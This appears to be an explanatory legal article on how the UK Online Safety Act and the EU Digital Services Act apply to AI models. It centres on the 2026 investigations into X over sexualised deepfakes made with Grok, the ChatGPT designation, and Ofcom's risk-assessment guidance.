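# How online-safety regulators audit AI models in use

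## The Grok case and the two online-safety laws

Online-safety laws make the companies that run websites and apps responsible for managing the harm their services can cause. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023* (OSA). In the EU, the European Commission enforces the *Digital Services Act* (2022) (DSA) against the largest services. Legislators wrote both laws chiefly to make platforms deal with what their users post. In January 2026, both regulators opened investigations into the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, an AI model that X offers as a feature. The two cases are an early test of whether laws about platforms can govern an AI model that the public is already using.

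### An AI model inside a social network

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or video in response to a request, called a prompt. A user might type a question and receive a paragraph, or upload a photograph with an instruction to change it. The developer trains the model on a very large collection of examples and does not write its answers, so nobody can list in advance everything it will produce. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests, and add filters that check incoming prompts and outgoing images.

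Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the parent company of X. It began as a general-purpose chatbot in November 2023. According to the trade publication PPC Land, X has been adding Grok to the network since 2024, letting users generate text and images or ask for background on a post. X made it free to all users in December 2024. Users can also prompt Grok through its own account on X.

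An integrated model, meaning one that a company offers inside another service, can spread its output more directly than a standalone chatbot. Someone who makes a fake picture in a private chat has to share it elsewhere before anyone else sees it. On X, users can make the picture and share it in the same place, and the person in the picture may well be part of the audience. The law firm CMS pointed out in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that putting a version of Grok into X gave its capacity for deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) a much wider reach.

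### The duty of care

The idea behind the OSA, a duty of care, is older than the current generation of AI models. In early 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom, began publishing proposals through the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, for regulating social media. Perrin and Woods (2018), in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, explained the concept for non-lawyers. Anyone under a duty of care must do some activity carefully where it affects particular people, and faces legal consequences if they don't and someone comes to harm. The duty "does not require a perfect record", but the company must have taken sufficient care.

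Woods and Perrin compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, because each is a place that a company owns, that many people use for different purposes, and that the owner has to keep reasonably safe. British law already covered such places with general duties, such as the one employers have owed their staff since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, because nobody could write a separate rule for everything that might happen in them. Most arguments about social media at the time were about whether a platform was a publisher, and so responsible for everything it carried, or an intermediary, and so largely immune. Woods and Perrin thought this debate was unproductive.

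*Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019), the fuller version of the proposal, summarised its principle as "system not content". Everything on a network happens in an environment that the company has built through its software, its terms of service and its spending on enforcing them, so the regulator should judge those choices. The proposed method came from pollution control. The regulator and the company agree on tests for harm and run them, the company spends money to reduce the level of harm, and then they test again.

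Under a rule of liability for single posts, a court would ask whether a fake nude image on X is unlawful and whether X is liable for it. Under a duty of care, a regulator asks whether X foresaw that people would make and spread such images, and what it did about it. A company can therefore host an illegal image without breaching its duty, if its precautions were good enough. It can also breach the duty before any illegal image appears, by launching a risky feature without any assessment.

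In 2018 Woods and Perrin wanted individuals to be able to sue to enforce the duty, provided they could show a systemic failing. By 2019 they had dropped the right to sue and left enforcement to a regulator with powers to demand information. They wanted the regulator to have those powers because companies may update their software more than once a day, and outside researchers see too little of it to run long studies without the company's help. The same difficulty arises with an AI model that its developer keeps adjusting.

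The government took up the approach in a 2019 White Paper, and Carnegie UK Trust said it was still the core of the bill that became the OSA.

### The Online Safety Act

The OSA became law on 26 October 2023. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the UK House of Commons (Woodhouse, 2026), the Act covers search engines and services on which people post and share content with one another. The sharing services, which include X, are "user-to-user services" under the Act. The relevant part of the Act is headed "duties of care", and these duties form a cycle.

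Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act first requires every user-to-user service to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that its users will come across illegal content. The company must consider separately each kind of priority illegal content, which is content tied to offences listed in the Act, such as child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It must also work out which of its features raise the risk. Under section 9(4), it must carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to the design or operation of the service.

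Section 10 then requires proportionate safety measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, to reduce the risks identified in the latest risk assessment, and to take illegal content down swiftly once the company knows of it. The Act therefore deals with individual posts by requiring systems designed to remove them. Whether a measure is proportionate depends partly on the findings of the risk assessment and partly on the company's size and capacity. A careless assessment weakens the protection that follows, because some of the safety duties apply only to the risks it identified. The duty to prevent encounters with priority illegal content applies whether or not the assessment identified the risk.

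Sections 11 and 12 impose a parallel pair of duties on services that children are likely to use, including "highly effective" age checks to keep pornography from them. Sections 20 and 21 require easy ways to report content and to complain. People who do not use the service can also report or complain if they are the subject of the content, which matters when a fake photograph shows someone who has never had an account. Section 22 adds a duty to have regard to free expression and privacy, and section 23 requires written records and regular reviews.

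The illegal content duties took effect in mid-March 2025 and the children's safety duties in late July. Grok was already on X by then, so X's first assessment under the Act had to cover Grok as it stood, and each significant change to Grok afterwards required a new assessment.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order the company to fix it and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to cut a service off from payment providers, advertisers or UK internet users. Woodhouse records that some critics see the Act as a threat to free expression and privacy, while others want it strengthened, in part to deal with AI.

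### The Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes "due diligence obligations" on platforms and does not use the phrase "duty of care". These obligations have their own chapter, which follows the one on when a platform is liable for users' content. The strictest apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has formally designated as very large. X is one of the designated platforms.

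The text that the Council of the European Union published sets out two main steps. Under Article 34, a very large service must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from its design, its functioning or the use people make of it. The article lists four groups of these:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
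- negative effects on elections, civic debate and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. These may include redesigning a feature or testing and adapting an algorithm.

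A company must carry out the assessment every year and before it deploys any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The pre-deployment requirement is the counterpart of section 9(4) of the OSA, though "critical impact" sounds like a higher bar than "significant change". The company has to keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

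The two laws use different terms but require much the same of a company that wants to add an image generator to a social network. The company has to assess the risks before launch, act on what it finds, and be able to show a regulator that it did both.

### The episode, December 2025 to January 2026

The Commission sent X a request for information about the Grok model on 19 September 2025, before the scandal. The request included questions about antisemitic content that the Grok account had produced that summer.

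PPC Land reports that on 25 December 2025 users documented Grok producing prohibited images of minors. Over the following days, X filled with photographs of real people, mostly women, that Grok had altered to remove their clothes or put them in underwear. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), a report for the broadcaster DW, gives "remove her clothes" as an example of a prompt that worked. It also cites a count by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, in which more than half of some 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal attire.

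Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect UK users, a deadline X met. Around the same time, X restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, reasoning that this would make it harder for anonymous users to abuse the tool. Indonesia still blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, after what it called an expedited assessment of the evidence (Ofcom, 2026).

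X announced stronger restrictions on 14 January. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users, including paying subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" the next day but continued its investigation. It had good reason to continue, because a fix in mid-January was little evidence of whether X had assessed the risk beforehand. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), expected Ofcom to focus on why the limits had not been part of the original design.

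The Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January.

### What each regulator set out to examine

Ofcom's case is against X Internet Unlimited Company, the provider of X. It does not cover xAI as the provider of the standalone Grok service. The six matters Ofcom named when it opened the investigation correspond to sections of the Act as follows.

| What Ofcom said it would examine | OSA section |
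|---|---|
| Whether X assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and did so again before significant changes | 9 |
| Whether X took appropriate steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing priority illegal content | 10 |
| Whether X took illegal content down swiftly once aware of it | 10 |
| Whether X had regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law | 22 |
| Whether X assessed the risk to UK children, and did so again before significant changes | 11 |
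| Whether X used highly effective age checks to keep pornography from children | 12 |

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), adds sections 20 and 21, on reporting and complaints. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to the duties about illegal content.

The Commission framed its case around Grok's deployment on X. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said it would examine whether X had diligently assessed and mitigated the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. It named three risks: the spread of illegal content, effects relating to gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It would also examine whether X had made a dedicated risk assessment of those functions before deploying them and sent the Commission the report. According to The News,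 a senior official told reporters that the Commission had grounds to believe X had carried out no such assessment. The official also said that X's recent changes did not resolve all the risks. The timing is simpler than in the UK because the DSA's duties already bound X when it began adding Grok in 2024. The Commission had opened an earlier case against the company in December 2023.

The Commission extended that earlier case on the same day. It was already investigating X's recommender system, the software that selects which posts each user sees, and X had just announced that it would switch to a Grok-based system. The Commission is therefore investigating Grok both as a generator of content and as the technology that determines how widely content spreads.

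The press release, which IT-Online reproduced, lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). The reference to Article 42(2) is puzzling because, in the adopted text, that paragraph covers what a platform must publish about its content moderation staff. The duty to send risk assessment reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4).

Neither regulator set out to rule on Grok's images one by one, and neither had used its law in this way on a generative model before, so some basic questions are unsettled. People could reach Grok through its public account on X, a Grok feature within X or a separate service, and it is far from clear that the same duties apply to all three. Proving a breach is a harder problem, because a regulator has to show that a company's assessment or safeguards fell short. A shocking image is only a start, particularly when the company can change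 the model overnight. Even if the method works for images of undressed people in a social feed, it is unclear whether it could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because some of their dangers may never appear in anybody's feed.

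## Which AI outputs and which AI companies the laws cover

The OSA and the DSA regulate services, so they cover an AI model only through a service that uses it. Whether a regulator can act on a fake nude image therefore depends on which service someone used to make it and, in the UK, on whether other people could see it. For example, the OSA treats Grok on X very differently from Grok in its own app, even if both produce the same picture.

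### Three ways into the Online Safety Act

The OSA covers an AI output if other users of the service can encounter it, if it is search content, or if it is pornography that the provider itself publishes. The Act generally does not cover any other output, however harmful.

The Grok case depends mostly on whether other users can encounter the output. UK law defines a user-to-user service as one on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service with a function for sharing qualifies even if nobody has shared anything yet, and regardless of what proportion of its content is shared. A chatbot app with a small public gallery of its users' pictures would be a user-to-user service even if nearly everyone used it alone.

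Ofcom applied this definition to chatbots more than a year before the Grok scandal, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. Users of a chatbot platform had also just made bots imitating two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom explained that a service is a user-to-user service if it lets several people talk to a chatbot together in a group chat, or if it lets people build their own chatbots and offer them to others. Everything that such a user-made chatbot produces counts as user-generated content. The Act therefore covers a private conversation with a character that another user designed, but may not cover the same conversation with a character that the company designed.

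Once someone shares an AI output on a user-to-user service, Ofcom treats it the same way as content made by a person, regardless of where it came from. For example, a deepfake used for fraud is treated like human-made fraudulent material, whether it came from the same platform or elsewhere. Ofcom repeated this in its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published less than three weeks before it contacted X about Grok.

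An output is search content if people encounter it in or through search results. A chatbot provides a search service if it can search more than one website or database. Ofcom's example is a standalone AI tool that answers a health question with live results from medical advice sites and patient forums. Providers of search services have their own duties of care, similar to those for user-to-user services.

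A separate part of the Act, Part 5, covers pornography and has much narrower requirements. A service with an AI tool that can generate pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from this material. Part 5 does not require the company to assess the risk of illegal images or to stop its model producing them.

Wherever a company is based, the Act applies to its user-to-user and search services if they have many UK users or target the UK. It also applies to services that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

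### Five hard cases

The Act can cover a service without covering everything on it. The table applies the three tests to outputs that look alike to the user.

| Output | Way into the OSA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Grok reply posted publicly on X | Other users can encounter it | X has the full set of duties about illegal content |
| An image made in a private Grok chat on X | Unclear until someone shares it, unless it is pornographic | X must still manage the risk that people use the feature to commit priority offences |
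| The same image, then shared on X | Other users can encounter it | X has the same duties as for an image made by a person |
| An image from the standalone Grok app | Only the pornography rules, if the app made it without a web search and users cannot share it with each other there | xAI must check ages if the image is pornographic |
| A chatbot answer that draws on a web search | Search content | The provider has the duties of a search service |

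The definition of a user-to-user service depends on content that a user generates, uploads or shares. X could argue that a public Grok reply is the company's own content, because it comes from the company's software through the company's account. The better view is probably that the person who typed the prompt generated the image with a tool that X supplied, since nothing would have appeared without the prompt. Neither Ofcom's letter nor its explainer addresses this point directly.

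Private chats are harder to classify, and Ofcom's wording is not quite consistent. In its February update on the investigation, Ofcom (2026) wrote that an image made without a web search is in scope only if it is pornographic or "can be shared with other users of the chatbot". A note to the same update describes user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other". Under the first wording, a share button would be enough to bring a private image under the Act, whereas the second would require a user to actually share the image.

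X has duties about the private chat on either reading, because some of its duties concern the service as well as individual pieces of content. Section 10(2)(b) requires a user-to-user service to mitigate the risk, identified in its risk assessment, that people will use it to commit or facilitate a priority offence. Section 10(4) extends this duty to how the company designs its features. X's private image generator is one of those features, and making a fake in private is an obvious first step towards posting it.

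The criminal law was also changing during the scandal. Possessing a sexual image of a child was already a crime in the UK, whether or not the image was artificial, and so was sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent. But creating such an image of an adult, or asking for one, became unlawful only on 6 February 2026. A man who used Grok in early January to digitally undress a colleague in a photograph, and showed nobody, had probably not committed this offence. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's guide to two Acts passed that April, creating and requesting these images will also become priority offences. That will strengthen X's duty to stop people from making them.

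Whether the Act covers a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the chatbot searched the web. The Act covers an answer based on a search of several sites as search content, but not an answer based on what the model learned in training if nobody else can see it. A chatbot might switch between the two from one question to the next, and the user may not notice any difference. Many answers also mix the two sources, and Ofcom's published guidance does not explain how to separate them.

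### Why Ofcom could investigate X and not standalone Grok's images

Ofcom could investigate X over Grok because X runs a user-to-user service. The standalone Grok service belongs to a different provider, xAI. Ofcom also considered investigating xAI when it opened the case against X.

On 3 February 2026 Ofcom announced that it was not investigating xAI "at this time". It said that, because of how the Act applies to chatbots, it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok in this case. The ability to search the web would not have changed this, because a chatbot can make an image without searching for anything. Ofcom did not list the features of the Grok app it had examined. Its conclusion applied to the app as it then was, and could change if the app added a new way for users to share pictures with one another.

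Ofcom did have some power over xAI and Grok, although some accounts say it had none. In the same statement, Ofcom said it was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks it posed. It was also examining whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the age-check rules for pornography. Ofcom could therefore have pursued xAI for letting a child see a pornographic image, but not for making an illegal image of a child. On the same day, the UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation into both companies under different legislation.

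If X had removed Grok's image tool in January and sent users to the separate app, this gap would have left the app largely outside the duty to assess and prevent illegal images. Fewer people might have seen the images, which would have been a gain, but the women in them would have had little protection from the OSA until somebody posted the images on a regulated service.

### Related systems in the Digital Services Act

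Unlike the OSA, the DSA has no test for each output. Its strictest duties apply to a designated service as a whole, and the risk assessment under Article 34(1) must cover that service "and its related systems". The DSA does not define related systems, though it makes clear that they include algorithmic systems. In ordinary terms, a related system works with the designated service and affects the risks the service creates, even if people might think of it as a separate product. A recommender system is a simple example.

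This makes an integrated model fairly easy to cover. X was already a very large platform, so it had to assess the risks of adding Grok, including those of images that users made privately. In October 2025, the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service that the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*.

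A standalone chatbot has no such host, so the Commission can apply the strictest duties to it only by designating the chatbot itself. To be designated, the chatbot must be an online platform or an online search engine.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which takes the figure from the Commission's list of designated services. The only other services in the category were Google Search (364 million) and Microsoft's Bing (119 million). The companies supply these numbers themselves, and the Commission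 publishes them without endorsing the method used to calculate them.

The legal question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. Under Article 3(j) of the DSA, a search engine must let users enter a query on any subject and search, in principle, all websites, and it must return results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web, because it takes a query, finds information across the web and returns it with links. The definition does not require a list of results. Some sites block ChatGPT, but the words "in principle" allow for that, and Google does not index the whole web either. EU lawmakers had also anticipated, in a recital to the AI Act, that a chatbot could work as a search engine.

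Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reached the same conclusion and pointed to a precedent for reading the DSA by function. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it looked past formal labels to decide who counted as the "provider" of a service. The article also noted that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. The Commission's reading is sensible, but it is an enforcer's reading, and a court could reject it.

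The European Commission reasoned in its full press release that ChatGPT can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. "Hybrid" here means that ChatGPT combines web search with other functions, chiefly conversation. The DSA has no hybrid category, so the Commission had to choose an existing one.

Calling ChatGPT a platform would have created a different problem, because EU law shields companies from some liability for material that they merely store for their users. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are other people's material, giving OpenAI a claim to this protection. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that ChatGPT has functions of a search engine,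 a platform and something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for that kind of publisher.

Lorente and Gardhouse maintain that search engines, like platforms, are a type of hosting service, partly because they store users' queries. If they are right, OpenAI might claim the liability shield even under the search label. Its claim would be weak for ChatGPT's answers, since the shield protects material that users provide and the answers come from OpenAI's model.

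### Whether the DSA covers plain chat

The declared figure of 159.1 million counts people who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, stress that these people are only part of its European audience, because the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. Someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election is probably using a search engine, but someone who spends an hour discussing whom to vote for may not be, even though that conversation could influence the vote far more.

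Lorente and Gardhouse would cover answers from memory as well as answers from web search. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge much as an index does, so answering from memory serves the same purpose as searching. This is a strained reading of Article 3(j), since a model that answers from memory does not search any website, though it fairly describes how many people use chatbots. Article 3(q), which covers how to count a search engine's users, also refers to information that the service has indexed. The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's ability to search the web.

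Vermeulen and Lemoine make a more promising argument when they suggest that the chat function could be a system related to the search service, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. The Commission's press release gives this some support, because it extends the Commission's powers of investigation beyond the designated service to "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine also observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. But the Snapchat comparison can also be used against including the chat function, because it shows that a designation can cover only part of an app.

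A practical reason to treat the two together is that ChatGPT's software determines automatically when to run a search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for about 46% of queries. A conversation about depression might involve a search in one reply and none in the next, so a risk assessment that covered only the searches would leave out much of what the user experienced. The boundary of the assessed product would also be hard to define.

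The Commission had not published the full decision when The Next Web reported on it in early September, and outside experts could not tell exactly what OpenAI had to do. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, thinks the strictest duties miss the risks of the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. She asked the Commission to explain how existing rules cover these risks.

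OpenAI does not yet have to commit to an answer in a risk assessment. The Commission's deadline for the additional duties is "by January 2027", four months after it notified the company, though PPC Land gave the end of December 2026. ChatGPT already had the general obligations of an online search engine.

The designation also depends on a service's number of users in the EU. A chatbot with 44 million monthly users there would stay below the DSA's most demanding tier even if its model were more capable than OpenAI's. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) described the designation as the first time a generative AI service had entered that tier.

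### The UK's power to close the gap

The UK government responded to the Grok scandal by promising to bring all chatbots under the OSA's duties about illegal content. Members of the House of Lords wanted something tougher and voted in March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system and had already tabled its own clause on 2 March. The clause became law on 29 April as section 248 of UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which also created criminal offences for certain image generators.

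Section 248 inserts section 216A into the OSA, which allows a government minister to amend the Act by regulations. Section 248 itself does not impose any duty on chatbots. The minister may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from "illegal AI-generated content", or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Illegal AI-generated content is AI-generated content that meets the OSA's existing definition of illegal content, with one of that definition's limits removed.

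An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can. Coverage under this definition doesn't depend on whether users could share the images or whether the app had searched the web, the two tests that kept standalone Grok's images out of scope. The definition is so broad that a shop with a help chatbot on its website would be an AI service, which is presumably why ministers may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds.

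Regulations could give these companies the illegal content duties that X already has, and give Ofcom its usual powers over them. Ministers could also go further than the current rules for platforms. Where a platform's duty covers only priority illegal content, section 216A(5) lets ministers impose a similar duty on AI services that covers all illegal content.

Many criminal offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so some will be awkward to apply to a model's output, which has no human author in the usual sense. Section 216A expressly allows ministers to amend the OSA's provisions on bots and automated tools, and this power may be meant to deal with the problem.

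The power has been in force since April, but the government appears to have made no regulations under it as of early December 2026. The Crime and Policing Act requires the government to report its progress to Parliament by 31 December, unless it lays draft regulations first. The standalone Grok app therefore remains outside the OSA's illegal content duties unless it has features that bring it within them. Osborne Clarke's judgement in June that the Crime and Policing Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services still seems right.

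### The argument over doing it quickly

The UK government argues that it needs a broad power because technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says the Act missed some chatbots because of "certain technicalities" of how they operate. Ministers wanted to act after a consultation without "waiting for another suitable bill". The memorandum adds that they could not write detailed duties into the Crime and Policing Bill because they did not yet have the evidence about which measures would work.

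Lorna Woods, whose work with William Perrin gave the OSA its duty of care, was among the critics. She told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that changing one Act through another is normal, but that the breadth of the powers concerned her. She estimated that this clause and a similar one in a bill about children would together equal about a third of the OSA. Parliament normally debates such rules line by line and can change them. Under section 216A, each House can only approve or reject the minister's whole proposal, so members who support most of it cannot remove a part they object to. The procedure does allow a debate, so Yan's article overstates the restriction when it describes a vote without any discussion of the merits.

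Woods also objected that the power covers only illegal activity, because the Crime and Policing Bill was about crime and any amendment to it had to be too. The problems with chatbots also include addiction and damage to mental health. "So you end up with a partial solution," she told Yan. The text of section 216A supports her objection. A chatbot that encourages a lonely adult to depend on it for company may do serious harm without producing anything illegal, and ministers could not use this power to regulate it. Children may get more protection through the other Act, which allows the government to restrict their access to online services and features. The government has consulted on minimum ages and time limits for their use of chatbots.

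Before the government published its clause, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued in the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would probably need their own rules because the OSA's are designed for social media and search. He feared that adding them would make an already complicated law more so, and preferred laws that set objectives and let companies work out how to meet them.

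The takedown duty supports his point. Removing an image quickly from X limits how many people see it, but in a private chat the person who asked for the image receives it at once and can save it, so the useful precautions are those that stop the model from making it. Copying the platform rules across would therefore give chatbot companies a duty that achieves little. In its memorandum, the government acknowledges that chatbots work differently from platforms and search engines and calls for "more tailored duties", and section 216A allows ministers to write different rules for different kinds of AI service. This does not address Fava's concern about complexity.

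Some of the others Yan interviewed were more sympathetic to the government. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said online threats emerge quickly and argued that the powers are not necessarily "a blank cheque", because they are tied to specific harms. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, thought parliamentary supervision would be "extremely limited" but noted that the OSA already let ministers add offences in a similar way. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK, however, warned against moving too fast because shortcuts "leave holes for companies to exploit".

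Events since April have weakened the case for haste. The clause became law in about two months, but so far it has created only a power and no duties. The government still needed to consult and gather evidence, so it might have used some of that time to give Parliament a fuller proposal. But once the evidence is ready, ministers can act without waiting for a new Act, which could still save a year or more.

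### Australia's more direct approach

Australia's online-safety law can cover generative AI whether or not a chatbot resembles a social network or a search engine. The *Online Safety Act 2021* allows the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, to make binding standards for parts of the industry and to register codes that the industry has drafted. One of these standards took effect in December 2024 and applies to a broad class of websites and apps. It has a category for generative AI services that carry a high risk of producing the most harmful material. Companies that run these services must take steps to stop people using them to make child sexual abuse material and pro-terror material.

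The Australian standard applies based on what a service can generate, so a private image is not exempt merely because nobody else has seen it. A standalone image generator that is not covered by the UK's duties about illegal content could fall under the Australian standard from its first day in use. The standard also has a category for platforms that distribute AI models to others, so some duties apply to companies other than the one running the chatbot.

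Australian codes that took effect in March 2026 deal with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. They cover AI companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and are meant to stop these chatbots from engaging children in sexual conversations or encouraging self-harm. The codes therefore cover some of what Woods thought the British power would miss. However, they protect children more than adults, and they still largely don't cover an adult's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

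## What counts as an adequate risk assessment

Once a law covers an AI feature, the company has to work out what harm the feature could do. The OSA requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, and the DSA requires very large services to assess their risks "diligently". Both phrases are too general to be much help in writing an assessment, so most of the detail comes from Ofcom's guidance and from cases in which regulators have criticised a company's assessment.

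### What "suitable and sufficient" means

Section 9 of the OSA, in the part headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, does not define "suitable and sufficient", but section 9(5) lists what an assessment must cover:

- the service's user base;
- the risk that users will encounter each kind of priority illegal content, and other illegal content, given how easily, quickly and widely content can spread;
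- the risk that people will use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence;
- the features that make these things more likely;
- the different ways in which people use the service;
- the nature and severity of the harm;
- how the company's design choices, business model and safety systems raise or reduce the risks.

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) adds that the assessment should be specific to the service and reflect its risks accurately. Accuracy is the more demanding requirement, because Ofcom can compare what a company wrote with what was happening on its service. Ofcom published the first version in December 2024 and the current one in June 2026, so the first applied during the Grok scandal.

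Ofcom recommends four steps:

1. The company identifies the kinds of illegal content it must assess, and checks its service against a Risk Profile, Ofcom's list of features with strong links to particular harms.
2. It assesses the likelihood and impact of each kind of content and gives each one a risk level.
3. It chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records its decisions.
4. It reports the results to senior management, monitors whether the measures work, and reviews the assessment at least once a year.

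A company may use its own method, but it must justify a separate risk level for each of the 18 kinds of priority illegal content.

The Risk Profile has no entry for generative AI. In the closest entry, for services where users post images, Ofcom tells companies to consider edited pictures, including deepfakes, that people might make with the service's own tools. Companies cannot rely on the Risk Profile alone, because the second step includes looking for risky features that Ofcom has not listed. Ofcom's longer review of the evidence, the Register of Risks, has begun to cover chatbots. According to Ofcom's *New priority offences*, it has added research on them to the chapter on suicide and self-harm.

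### Evidence for a feature that nobody has used

Ofcom expects every company to consider "core" evidence, such as users' complaints, data about users, reviews of past incidents and evidence that existing safeguards work. Ignoring any of it may make an assessment inadequate. Services should normally add "enhanced" evidence if they are large (generally more than 7 million UK users) or have several risk factors for the same harm. Enhanced evidence includes product tests, content moderation results, outside audits, independent experts' views, and consultation with users or groups that represent them.

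Core evidence mostly concerns the past, so it is weak for a new AI feature. An image editor that has not launched, for example, has no user complaints to review. Ofcom partly addresses this by describing product testing as "particularly likely to be appropriate" for new features without a history of wide use. Ofcom lets the company choose its enhanced evidence, so it does not strictly require a test. But if the company has already tested the feature, it should take the results into account, because core evidence includes any relevant information it holds.

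### From likelihood and severity to a risk level

The possible risk levels are high, medium, low and negligible. Ofcom gives no formula for combining likelihood with impact, and it warns companies not to apply its tables mechanically.

Likelihood depends partly on how many of the relevant risk factors a service has. The Risk Profile lists nine for intimate image abuse. A social network such as X has at least five, because it is a social media service on which people can send direct messages, send group messages, post pictures and repost them. The likelihood is therefore considerable even without an AI image tool. Evidence that illegal content is already appearing counts for more than the number of risk factors.

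Impact depends on how many people the content could harm, including people who do not use the service, and how badly. Severe harm can justify a high rating even if it affects few people, and a small number of severe cases is enough to rule out a low rating. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company should choose the higher rating. Safeguards can lower a rating if the company can show that they work. But evidence of a substantial amount of illegal content normally means high risk, whatever the safeguards.

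Ofcom has a separate table for images of child sexual abuse. Under it, a social network with many risk factors can generally claim low risk only if its systems make such images very unlikely, and Ofcom would usually expect those systems to check every image. Ofcom's example combines hash matching with automated classifiers. Hash matching compares a file with a database of known illegal images, so it cannot recognise a newly generated picture. An AI image tool therefore depends mainly on the model's refusals and on classifiers, which can classify unfamiliar images by their contents.

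The risk rating affects what the company has to do next. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend some safety measures only for services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm. A company that adopts every measure applicable to it counts as complying with the related safety duties, so underrating a risk can save it money.

### Image editing and silent updates

Section 9(4) requires a further assessment for a "significant change", which Ofcom describes as one reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. On a large service, even a relatively minor change is likely to qualify. Ofcom's examples include adding a functionality, changing the rules on adult content, and putting a new machine learning model into an existing recommender system. Dropping a safety measure may also qualify, but a very minor or routine change should not. The new assessment must cover the change's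 effects, including any on other parts of the service. Under Ofcom's *Record keeping and review guidance*, the company must also review its compliance as soon as practicable after making the change.

Adding image editing to an existing chatbot easily meets this threshold. It is a new functionality, and it makes an offence easier to commit, since someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague needs only a photograph of her and a one-sentence prompt. Ofcom tells companies to consider whether a change affects the ability of "bad actors" to commit offences.

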